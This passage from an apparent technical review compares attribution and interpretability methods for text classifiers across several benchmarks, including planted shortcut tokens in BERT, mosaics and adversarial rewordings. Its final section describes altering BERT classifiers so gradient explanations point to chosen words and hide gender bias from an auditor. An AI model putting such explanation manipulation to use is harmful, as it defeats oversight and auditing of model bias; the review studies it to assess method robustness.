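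### What clean neurons mean for rotated axes

PCA replaces a model's own axes with new ones, which matters more if the original axes are meaningful. Two studies from late 2026 challenge the long-standing view that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

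If that is right, running PCA on neurons can make them harder to understand. Suppose one neuron responds to praise for the acting and another to praise for the plot. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is $r$. The covariance matrix and its eigenvectors are

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ r & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

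For any positive $r$, even 0.01, the first component is an equal mixture of the two neurons and the second is their difference. PCA therefore turns two clear concepts, praise for acting and praise for plot, into "praise in general" and "acting rather than plot". PCA also treats the two ends of an axis as opposites. If a neuron represents one concept when it is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, a component built from it combines both.

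The neuron findings don't transfer directly to most uses of PCA, which analyze hidden states. A neuron usually means one number inside a layer's feed-forward network, where an activation function acts on each number separately. A hidden state is the sum of the outputs of many layers, and its dimensions have less reason to correspond to single concepts. Some dimensions do stand out as outliers, but that doesn't show that the rest are easy to interpret. For studies that do apply PCA to neurons, the unrotated neurons are an obvious comparison and require no extra computation.

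## How do the three methods score when the right answer is known?

Holmström and colleagues could tell that PCA had discarded something important because they knew the language of every sentence. In most tests of IG and GradientSHAP, nobody knows in advance which words the classifier relies on, so researchers usually remove the top-scored words and measure how far the output falls. A few groups have instead built tests in which they know what a good method should find.

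### What a removal test measures

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) points out that removing words quickly produces texts outside the original data distribution, such as sentences without a verb. For example, masking three tokens of "Dull plot, but wonderful acting." can leave little besides "plot", "but" and punctuation, which is unlike any review in the training data. If a classifier outputs about 0.5 for any fragment it doesn't recognise, and a review starts at 0.95, its score falls by about 0.45 whichever words are removed first. This may be one reason why random attributions had almost the same comprehensiveness as IG on IMDb reviews (0.182 against 0.185).

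One fix is to use a masked language model such as BERT to fill the gaps with likely words. According to Mariotti and colleagues, researchers have limited this to 20% of the tokens because these models are designed to work with most of the text visible.

Removal can also favour a method that happens to use the same replacement as the test. Suppose a classifier adds up the effects of two words, and it reacts to [MASK] almost as it reacts to word A:

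| Word | Drop in output if padding replaces it | Drop in output if [MASK] replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |

Because the effects are additive, the IG scores equal these drops. IG ranks A first with a padding reference and B first with a [MASK] reference. If the test removes one word by padding it, the padding version scores higher, 3 to 2. If the test uses [MASK] instead, the [MASK] version scores higher, 2 to 1. Both versions describe the classifier correctly, so the result depends only on which replacement the tester chose.

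Before tests with known answers became common, researchers evaluated explanations using substitutes for the right answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* lists human judgements, gradients, internal representations, changes in predicted probability and simpler surrogate models, and notes that they led to conflicting recommendations. The 2020 diagnostic study by Atanasova and colleagues, which dates from this period, used both human annotations and masking. It could therefore compare methods on several criteria, but it could not check the methods against words that the classifier was known to use.

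### Planted tokens

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* creates such words by adding new tokens to the vocabulary and making them decide the label. The procedure works as follows:

1. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the new tokens at random positions and set the label according to a fixed rule. The training set grows by 20%.
2. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
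3. Test both on texts that all contain the planted tokens. The first model should be right almost every time, and the second should be right half the time.
4. Measure how often an attribution method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

The models passed the check in the third step. Those trained on the enlarged data classified at least 99.7% of the planted texts correctly, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Adding the planted data lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. The researchers also planted tokens that reversed a text's original label, which pushes the model more strongly to ignore the other words, and got very similar results.

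In the first of three rules, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if a particular context token also appears. In the third, two tokens appear together and their order determines the label. The table shows the percentage of planted tokens ranked first (for the first rule) or in the top two (for the others). The percentages are for SST-2, IMDb and toxic comments, in that order. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes words in sequence. IG used logits and 100 steps.

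| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, L2 norm of gradient | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 / 87 / 99 | 100 / 96 / 100 |
| BERT, LIME | 98 / 99 / 100 | 88 / 77 / 59 | 77 / 71 / 78 |
| BERT, IG from [MASK] | 71 / 99 / 69 | 58 / 62 / 50 | 71 / 61 / 47 |
| BERT, IG from padding | 79 / 28 / 36 | 27 / 47 / 46 | 14 / 27 / 18 |
| BERT, IG from zeros | 29 / 59 / 41 | 58 / 35 / 43 | 31 / 50 / 47 |
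| BERT, gradient × input | 29 / 59 / 41 | 58 / 35 / 43 | 31 / 50 / 47 |
| LSTM, L2 norm of gradient | 95 / 100 / 37 | 50 / 50 / 54 | 51 / 52 / 56 |
| LSTM, IG from zeros | 100 / 99 / 100 | 72 / 67 / 95 | 83 / 80 / 95 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 100 / 100 / 100 | 76 / 35 / 68 | 92 / 81 / 88 |

The main IG experiment on BERT had eight settings: logits or probabilities, a baseline of zeros or [MASK], and 100 or 1,000 steps. [MASK] with logits worked best, but the norm of a single gradient beat it on every rule and dataset except single tokens in IMDb, where they tied. On the LSTM the order was mostly reversed, so testing only one of the two models would lead to the wrong choice of method for the other.

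With a zero reference, IG on BERT gave the same results as the gradient multiplied by the input, to the nearest percentage point, in all nine cases. The earlier derivation predicts this if the path scales the whole summed embedding towards zero before layer normalisation. The paper doesn't specify whether the position vectors were scaled too, so the match only suggests that the derivation applies here.

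The average ranks reveal something else about these failures. In SST-2, gradient × input put the single planted token first in 29% of texts, and its average position over all texts was 17. Its average position in the other 71% must therefore have been

$$\frac{17 - 0.29 \times 1}{0.71} \approx 23.5$$

SST-2 texts have only about 20 tokens before planting, so the token usually ranked at or near the bottom. The same calculation for IMDb gives position 257, in texts about ten times as long. The method apparently detected the planted token but often gave it a large score with the wrong sign. That would explain why the norm, which ignores signs, did so well. A possible cause is that, according to the derivation, the signed sums should be so close to zero that small numerical errors could decide their sign. The paper doesn't report norms of IG scores, so IG might do much better on BERT if the 768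 numbers were combined differently.

Other researchers had earlier tried to find single planted tokens in SST-2 and succeeded only 12% to 13% of the time. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* attributes this to averaging the numbers for each token instead of taking their norm. That makes sense for gradients, but for IG the average ranks tokens the same way as the signed sum, so the reference or another setting would also have to be part of the explanation.

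The results come from a single training run per model, and the planted tokens are much simpler than most of what a sentiment classifier learns. They are still a good model of one practical problem. BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and a developer would want an explanation to reveal this.

### Mosaics of several texts

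Mariotti and colleagues avoid artificial tokens by joining whole sentences into a "mosaic". Half of the sentences belong to a target class, such as "positive", and the other half to other classes. A good method should give positive scores to words in the target sentences and negative scores to words in the others. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive scores in a group of sentences and $N$ the sum of the sizes of the negative ones, with each sentence's scores divided by its length. The TextFocus score is

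$$\frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

If the target sentences have positive scores of 0.6 and negative scores of 0.1, and the other sentences have positive scores of 0.1 and negative scores of 0.4, the result is $1.0/1.2 = 0.83$. Random scores give about 0.5. The formula doesn't require annotators to mark words. The researchers used only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

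They tested DistilBERT classifiers on mosaics of four SST-2 sentences, four tweets labelled with emotions, or two IMDb reviews:

| Method | SST-2 | Emotions | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from [UNK] | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.830 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| GradientSHAP from [MASK] | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT from [MASK] | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Gradient × activation | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

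IG was the best method overall, although LIME beat it on IMDb. When the researchers replaced the trained SST-2 model with one that had random weights, IG's average score fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so it depends on what the model learned.

GradientSHAP's result is weak evidence about the method itself. IG did well with every special token the researchers tried as a reference, including [MASK], and GradientSHAP with one reference and no noise converges to IG. A score near 0.5 therefore suggests too few samples, added noise or a fault in the setup. The researchers tried to prevent sampling problems by adding steps or samples until the completeness error fell below 1%. That rule works reasonably well for IG, but the sum of GradientSHAP's scores varies randomly and can fall within 1% of the correct total by chance while the individual scores are still far off. The printed formula also keeps the error's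 sign, so a large negative error would pass too.

Mosaics are a coarse test because a method that gave all the credit for "A wonderful film." to the full stop would get the same TextFocus score as one that credited "wonderful". Like removal tests, they also have the weakness of giving the classifier unfamiliar inputs, since one trained on single reviews has rarely processed four unrelated ones joined together. The researchers checked one part of this problem by repeating the same sentence several times in a mosaic. IG ranked its words similarly in every copy, with an average overlap of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

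### Sentences that differ only in gender

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built sentences whose label depends only on grammatical gender. Each of the 1,610 base sentences has a female, a male and a non-binary version, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt", "He touches the heart of his Uncle" and "They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling". In this variant of the dataset, all gendered words change. In a harder variant, only the words that refer to the subject change, so "Aunt" stays the same in all three versions.

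The words that change are the known answer. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on these words, after the scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If a four-word sentence has two gendered words and a method gives them 0.9 and 0, its mass accuracy is 0.9. The method isn't penalized for giving the second word 0, because the model might need only one of the two.

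Wilming and colleagues trained different parts of BERT and compared eight attribution methods. IG consistently had the highest mass accuracy on the BERT models, followed by GradientSHAP and LIME. Most methods scored below 0.25 on the harder variant and often above 0.25 on the easier one. Even a good method therefore put much of its attribution on words unrelated to the label.

GradientSHAP's strong result on GECOBench is surprising because the researchers used each method's default settings, and Captum's default for GradientSHAP is only five samples. GradientSHAP scored at chance on mosaics, where the researchers had tried to choose the number of samples more carefully. This may be partly because the GECOBench score depends only on whether attribution lands on the right words, while a mosaic score also depends on the sign.

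The known answer in GECOBench is which words are associated with the label, and these may differ from the words the model uses. The best score on the BERT models came from a method that ignores the model and scores each word by its covariance with the label across the dataset. Wilming and colleagues intend this method as an approximate upper limit for mass accuracy, but its high score also shows that mass accuracy can't test faithfulness.

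GECOBench defends its choice by arguing that the idea of features a model "uses" is misleading. Suppose one input records a review's sentiment plus the reviewer's general grumpiness, and another records only the grumpiness. A model can subtract the second from the first to isolate the sentiment. The second input, which statisticians call a suppressor, is unrelated to the label but necessary for the subtraction. A faithful method should give it a large score, which GECOBench would count as an error.

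The scores again depended on the model. Wilming and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention layer from scratch, so pretraining could not have introduced gender stereotypes. On this network, the gradient multiplied by the input performed best and almost matched the covariance method. Among the BERT models, retraining or fine-tuning only the embeddings and the classification layer improved mass accuracy on the easier variant, even though all the trained models classified at least 98.7% of those sentences correctly. They conclude that biases in the pretrained embeddings affected the attributions. If they are right, part of the gap between IG's score and a perfect score reflects what BERT had learned rather than a failure of IG.

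### AXBENCH: finding texts that contain a concept

The worst result for IG comes from AXBENCH, in which Wu and colleagues tested methods on 500 concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that contained it. The model under study, a 2-billion or 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, wrote another 72 without it. The evaluation texts included harder cases in which a related word had a different meaning. For a concept about rivers, a text about a financial bank would be one. Each method had to give texts with the concept higher scores than texts without it. The table shows the average AUROC at two layers of each model.

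| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
| IG | 0.426 | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 |
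| Input × gradient | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 |

A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 without using Gemma's hidden states, so most of these concepts are easy to detect. Input × gradient averaged 0.246, which is much worse than guessing. Reversing the order of its scores would give 0.754, which is better than PCA. Its scores evidently tracked something related to the concept, but in the wrong direction.

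Wu and colleagues don't explain the scores below 0.5, but their description of the method suggests several causes. Gemma generates text and has no output that indicates whether a text contains a given concept, so they trained a small classification head on the last token's final hidden state and used the gradient methods to explain the head's output. The scores therefore reflect both this head and the layers of Gemma between the tested layer and the head.

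They then added up the absolute values of the numbers for each token, which discards the difference between evidence for the concept and evidence against it. Suppose a text about bridges has one token with a score of +0.4, and a text about cooking has one with −0.7 because the head treats "simmer" as evidence against bridges. With absolute values, the cooking text scores higher, so the two texts are ranked in the wrong order even though IG identified the most important token in each.

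Saturation could push the results below 0.5, not just towards it. If the head's output is a probability $p$, its gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for a hard text with $p = 0.6$ and 0.0099 for an easy one with $p = 0.99$. With equal logit gradients, the hard text would score about 24 times as high. A head that gives probabilities near 1 to texts with the concept and near 0.5 to hard texts without it would therefore rank the hard texts higher. IG should be less affected by saturation, and its AUROC was indeed closer to 0.5. This remains a hypothesis, because the paper doesn't give the distribution of the head's probabilities.

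The reference input is another likely problem. Wu and colleagues used the input embedding of a space as the reference for hidden states at layer 10 or later, where it may not represent missing information. They used 50 steps for the smaller model but only 5 for the larger one.

Finally, the paper is inconsistent about how token scores were combined into a score for the whole text. The method section and the appendix describe taking the maximum, but the results section describes taking the mean. This choice can change which of two texts scores higher. Token scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher maximum than 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but a lower mean (0.37 against 0.5). The maximum also tends to rise with the number of tokens, which matters if texts with and without the concept differ in length.

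The experiment is good evidence that unsigned IG scores, pooled in this way, don't detect concepts. It doesn't test IG well as an attribution method, because AUROC here compares whole texts, while attribution compares tokens within a text. Keeping the signs wouldn't make the test fair either. By completeness, the signed scores sum to the head's output for the text minus its output for the reference, so using that sum as a detector would mostly measure how good the head is.

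PCA was better suited to this test, since it produces a direction that can score any text. The main problem may have been the direction's sign, because Wu and colleagues' definition of the PCA method has no step for choosing it. If half of the components pointed toward the concept and half pointed away, the average would be 0.5 even if every one of them was informative. PCA's 0.652 could therefore combine some strong directions with some reversed ones. Fitting PCA only to texts that contained the concept mattered less, since Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they included the other texts. Both PCA and LAT did much worse when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, which is closer to how rare a concept is in practice.

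Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AXBENCH was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to help choose and label autoencoder features, the features changed the model's output almost as effectively as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. Their argument is about steering, so it doesn't alter the detection scores for IG or PCA. Labels also helped autoencoders with detection in the original results. Their average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept. IG, GradientSHAP and PCA received no such correction.

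### Do attributions predict the effect of changing a feature?

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, published in October 2026, uses the measured effects of interventions as the known answer. The researchers took 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained a probe to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from such features, and computed SHAP and IG scores for the probe. They then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how the logit of "wonderful" changed relative to the logit of "awful".

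The rank correlations mentioned earlier, between the size of each feature's score and the size of its effect, are statistically significant but weak, at about 0.26 to 0.28. In tests on ten random sets of 20 features instead of all 116, no individual result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The correlation between the sign of the scores and the direction of the effects was close to zero. With a linear probe, it was −0.054 for both SHAP and IG. With a small neural network, it was −0.157 for SHAP and −0.046 for IG. None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. The raw weights of the linear probe had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction.

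Averaging probably explains much of this failure. For a linear probe, SHAP, IG and the gradient multiplied by the change in input all give feature $j$ the same average score:

$$w_j\,(\bar x_j - b_j)$$

$w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average value in the 2,000 evaluation sentences, and $b_j$ is its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from SST-2, so the two averages should be nearly equal. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and averages of 0.30 and 0.31. Its score is −0.02, although raising the feature's value makes the probe's prediction more positive. Slightly different background sentences could have made the score positive. The size of the score is still somewhat informative, because features with large weights or widely varying values tend to have scores further from zero.

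Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging, and they predicted direction slightly better than chance. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation between local SHAP scores and the direction of the effect was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one. For the averaged scores, the correlations were −0.311 and −0.438. The scores for a single prediction were therefore a better guide to which way a feature pushes that prediction, though still a weak one.

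Another difference is that the scores explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise positive reviews without making GPT-2 more likely to continue with "wonderful". Some of the missing correlation may come from this difference rather than from errors in the attributions. An easy check would be to measure how each intervention changes the probe's own output. For the linear probe, the weights predict this change exactly.

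SHAP, IG and the simpler gradient method agreed with each other (rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80) much more than with the measured effects when applied to the neural probe. Showing that a new method agrees with IG may therefore not validate it, because methods that share a probe and a background can agree by making the same mistakes.

In a second experiment, the researchers edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew the source of the change. In some, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. In others, they deleted the only sentiment word. They then tested whether high scores identified the features that the edit had changed:

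| Edit | AUROC, SHAP for the sentence | AUROC, average SHAP or IG | AUROC, probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a sentiment word | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Deleted a sentiment word | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads its effect across many features, each of which changes too little to detect. There may be a simpler reason for the sentence-level result. If the scores describe the edited sentence, any feature the deletion switched off has a value of zero, so its score depends only on how common the feature is in the background. To measure a deleted word's effect, one could use the original sentence as the input and the edited one as the reference.

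The study used one version of SHAP designed for linear models and another for neural networks, rather than GradientSHAP. With enough samples, GradientSHAP would give the same scores for the linear probe, but its scores could differ for the neural probe.

### Why IG ranks first in one test and near the bottom in another

The five experiments all report results for "IG", but they apply it in very different ways:

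| Test | Model that the scores explain | Known answer | Reference for IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tokens | BERT or LSTM classifier | Tokens that determine the label | Zeros or a special token |
| Mosaics | DistilBERT classifier | Sentences from the target class | [UNK] |
| GECOBench | BERT classifier | Words associated with the label | Captum's default |
| AXBENCH | Head added to Gemma 2 | Texts that contain a concept | Embedding of a space |
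| Autoencoder features | Probe on GPT-2's features | Effect on GPT-2's output | Average of 100 sentences |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each test counts as the right answer. IG came first overall on mosaics and on the BERT models in GECOBench, where a method gets partial credit for putting most of its attribution in the right place. The test with a single planted token is stricter, because a method that ranks the token second gets no credit. If a method gives "wonderful" a score of 0.41 and the planted token 0.40, it loses a full point in the planted-token test but almost nothing in a mosaic. AXBENCH tests for differences between texts, which IG isn't designed to measure.

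A method's score depends on the model, even when everything else stays the same. On single planted tokens, gradient × input was perfect on the LSTM and mostly wrong on BERT. In GECOBench, it ranked first on the one-layer network but not on BERT. Layer normalisation could explain the difference between the LSTM and BERT, since BERT has it and a standard LSTM doesn't. Results on one architecture are therefore weak evidence about another. None of these tests measured token attributions on a classifier built from a recent large language model.

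There is less evidence on GradientSHAP, and it is even less consistent. The method was among the top three in GECOBench, performed at chance on mosaics, and was among the worst in the comparison by Aghababaei and colleagues on RoBERTa. Shapley methods applied to the input did well in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, but they treat whole tokens as players, so GradientSHAP wouldn't necessarily do as well.

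The planted-token datasets and models are public, so researchers could directly test several of these explanations. They could run IG and GradientSHAP on the same BERT classifier from the same [MASK] reference, with 300 gradients each, and report both the signed sum and the norm for every token. If the norm finds nearly all the planted tokens, the poor results for IG on BERT come mainly from how researchers combined the 768 numbers IG produces for each token.

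## Do the explanations stay the same when the model or the text barely changes?

The tests with known answers used a fixed model and a fixed set of texts. In practice, developers retrain classifiers, and people express the same opinion in different words. Suppose a retrained classifier still labels "Dull plot, but wonderful acting." positive, but the top-scored word changes from "wonderful" to "acting". We can't tell from the label alone whether the explanation method is unreliable or the classifier now reaches the same label in a different way.

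### Retraining with another random seed

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights of the classification layers. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", one training run may produce a classifier that responds only to "wonderful", while another may produce one that responds only to "superb". Both classifiers label the review correctly, but a faithful method has to explain them differently. Different explanations are clearly a fault in the method only if the two classifiers give equal outputs for every input. IG avoids this fault because it satisfies implementation invariance.

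In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured how much explanations change after retraining. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on financial headlines, SST-2, IMDb and biographies labelled by profession. For each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, they trained a second model that differed only in the starting weights of its classification layers. They also made an "untrained" model by replacing the first model's classification layers with random ones. The two trained models agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions.

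For texts on which two models agreed, the researchers compared the top 25% of tokens. Their measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists of five tokens that share three have an overlap of 3/7, or 43%. Random lists would overlap by about 14%. IG used the unknown token as its reference, 50 steps and the L2 norm. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations:

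| Method | Two trained models | Trained and "untrained" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Zafar and colleagues treat the two trained models as almost functionally equivalent and conclude that the methods fail the test. But agreeing on most labels is much weaker than agreeing on every output, so the 56% for IG may partly reflect real differences between the models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns, though, that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

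IG's worse result in the second column is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because the "untrained" models had kept their encoders, the layers below the classification layers. Fine-tuning could adjust the last two encoder layers, and the "untrained" model kept any such changes from the model it was compared with. Some of these models clearly retained information about the task. One classified 80% of SST-2 sentences correctly. Another got only 20% of IMDb reviews right, but IMDb has two equally common classes, so reversing its answers would give 80%. The L2 norm can also raise the overlap because it discards signs, so a word that counts for the label in one model and against it in the other can rank first in both. KernelSHAP keeps the signs, which may explain part of its drop to 29%.

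In another test, Zafar and colleagues replaced the top-scored tokens one by one until the predicted label changed. On an "untrained" BERT, whose classification layers were random, they had to replace 43% of the tokens in SST-2 sentences when using IG scores and 49% when using random scores. They consider IG's better result a failure because the model had not learned the task. That seems wrong, because the model still computes something, and a faithful method should explain it.

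The same measure can also compare ways of reducing the 768 numbers per token to one score. On the trained BERT, IG needed 38% of the tokens with the L2 norm and 71% with a dot product with the input, which keeps the signs. Random scores needed 61%. The signed version was worse than random in 13 of the 16 combinations, which supports the earlier suspicion that signed sums contributed to IG's poor results on planted tokens.

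### Two hundred copies of one classifier

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a model for each task, using RoBERTa for English and its relative CamemBERT for French. They explained each copy's predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which always gives the same scores for the same model and text, and correlated each copy's scores with the average scores of the other copies.

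When the classes of ten-word sentences differed only in whether they contained "John" or "James", the explanations were almost identical across copies. When a random word replaced "James", the correlation for sentences without "John" fell to about 0.7. Their label now depended on the absence of "John", but the method can only score words that are present. On real texts, explanations were more stable for abstracts in astrophysics and number theory than for French news and opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the scientific vocabularies are easier to tell apart.

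In the "John" control, where only one word was decisive, the method found that word in nearly every copy, so lower stability on harder tasks probably reflects, at least in part, real differences between the copies. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, argue that researchers should therefore describe the distribution of explanations over many training runs. They also tested a logistic regression on linguistic features. Its training always converges to the same solution, so its explanations don't vary, but it was slightly less accurate than CamemBERT.

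Some patterns persist across retraining even when individual explanations change. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods consistently favored certain words and positions across seeds, although the top token often differed. The training method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is meant to make runs comparable by giving each one the same list of concepts and the same reference input. This removes two sources of variation, but separately trained models can still use the concepts differently.

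No published study seems to have repeated Zafar and colleagues' tests with IG or GradientSHAP on a classifier built from a recent large language model.

### Scores for sentences

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tested whether scoring whole sentences makes explanations more stable. For IG, they added up the token scores in each sentence. For KernelSHAP, they could also score sentences directly by removing them whole. They used the same four types of model on IMDb reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, some of which had a promotional tone.

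With direct KernelSHAP scores, using sentences increased the overlap between two trained models in 8 of 12 settings and reduced the overlap with an "untrained" model in 10, both of which are improvements. With IG, the overlap between trained models rose in 7 settings and stayed the same in 1, but the overlap with the "untrained" model also rose in 10. IG's sentence scores may therefore depend partly on something unrelated to training, such as sentence length.

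The size of the gains is hard to interpret because the sentence lists are short. A review with eight sentences has two in its top quarter, so the overlap can only be 0, 1/3 or 1. For BERT on IMDb, the top sentences matched exactly in 53% of reviews and the top tokens in none, but an average review has more than 50 tokens in its top quarter, and lists that long hardly ever match exactly.

The researchers also asked people to classify texts with the top 10% highlighted. On IMDb, people were right 87% of the time without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words. On the Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 65% and 61%. The difference between sentences and words was not statistically significant by the study's threshold on either dataset. Sentence scores made KernelSHAP more stable, but they are much less precise, and the evidence that they help people is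 weak.

### Replacing a few words

A reworded text is a new input, so no axiom requires its explanation to stay the same. A change in the explanation is correct if the rewording made the classifier rely on different words, but it is a fault if the classifier still uses the corresponding words in the same way.

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) searched for rewordings that change the explanation as much as possible. Their program, TextExplanationFooler, finds the words whose removal changes the attributions most and tries up to 15 synonyms for each. It keeps the synonym that changes the attributions most without changing the predicted label. In one news story, a few replacements reduced the correlation between the old and new IG scores to −0.07, while the probability of the class "World" only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. On all five datasets,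 the search lowered correlations more than random synonyms did. None of the six model types had clearly more robust IG explanations than the others.

The synonyms often sounded odd, so Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, used a masked language model to suggest words that fit the sentence. They scored each attack by

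$$k = \frac{(1 - r)/2}{\text{distance between the two texts}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of attributions. A high $k$ means that a small change to the text caused a large change in the explanation. When the new attack changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key", $r$ was −0.05 and $k$ was 30. The older attack produced "newspaper the delete key", with an $r$ of 0.6 and a $k$ of 1.1.

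For most combinations of model, attribution method and dataset, the new attack's overall $k$ was 30% to 50% higher than the older one's when sentence encoders measured the distance in meaning, and 50% to 150% higher when the distance measured the loss of fluency. These gains combine larger changes in the explanations with less noticeable edits, so they don't mean that the explanations changed 30% to 150% more.

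The correlations also make some of the examples look more alarming than they are. In the news story, one replacement changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", a different person. In another example, the probability of the predicted class rose from 0.78 to 0.95. By completeness, IG scores for that probability would have to add up to 0.17 more with the same reference, so the explanation had to change to some extent.

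Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object that a model may process two similar texts differently and still give them the same label. In a two-class task, even random reasoning would keep the label half the time. They demonstrated this with a two-part model. The first part selects about 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence and the second part receives only those words, so the words the model used are known without any attribution method. After an attack changed up to 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a version that kept the same label even though the model selected none of the words it had selected before, or their synonyms. With up to 20% changed, the share was 50.5%.

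This model makes hard selections, so its reasoning may shift more abruptly than that of an ordinary BERT classifier. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that the attribution method is at fault. Masking "press" in one text and "hit" in the other would test this directly. If the classifier's output changes by the same amount but the scores for the two words differ greatly, the method is the most likely cause.

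Ordinary paraphrases change explanations less than a search for the worst case does. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), a stability score for SHAP explanations fell by 10% to 23% on the SST-2 and IMDb test sets, depending on the dataset and model. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added a single token to the end of each of ten prompts. The most important tokens before and after the change overlapped by 62% for GPT-3.5, 45% for Llama 3.1 and 44% for Claude 2.1. Ten prompts are too few to rank the models, and the study used a perturbation method instead of IG.

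High stability doesn't prove that a method is good, because one that always gave the first word the top score would be perfectly stable. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose rankings are slightly less stable in exchange for being less affected when a prompt repeats the same information.

### Same predictions, misleading gradients

Someone with access to a classifier can also change its explanations deliberately. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) describes adding a component to BERT classifiers that hardly affected the output but had large gradients for chosen words. The altered models gave the same predictions as the originals 99% of the time on sentiment and 98% of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

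In the sentiment test, plain gradients ranked the first word highest in 8.3% of texts before the model was altered and in 99.5% afterwards. The gradients correctly describe how the altered model responds to tiny changes in the embeddings, but no rewording produces changes that small. The new explanation is wrong about which words determined the label.

IG's figure rose only slightly, from 2.2% to 2.8%. Completeness helps explain why. If the added component responds only to the first word, its IG score for that word equals the change in the component's output, which is close to zero. When Wang and colleagues also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients, IG ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentiment texts, but in only 5.6% of texts in the other task. IG can therefore be manipulated, though less easily than a plain gradient.

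Such changes could hide bias from an auditor. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, in which gender was a strong clue. Before the manipulation, the average plain-gradient score of gendered pronouns was 15% above that of other tokens. Afterwards it was 56% below, but their average IG score stayed well above that of other tokens. Wang and colleagues recommend using several very different methods, because a change that distorts one method's scores may not affect the others.

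### Is the model unstable, or only the estimate?

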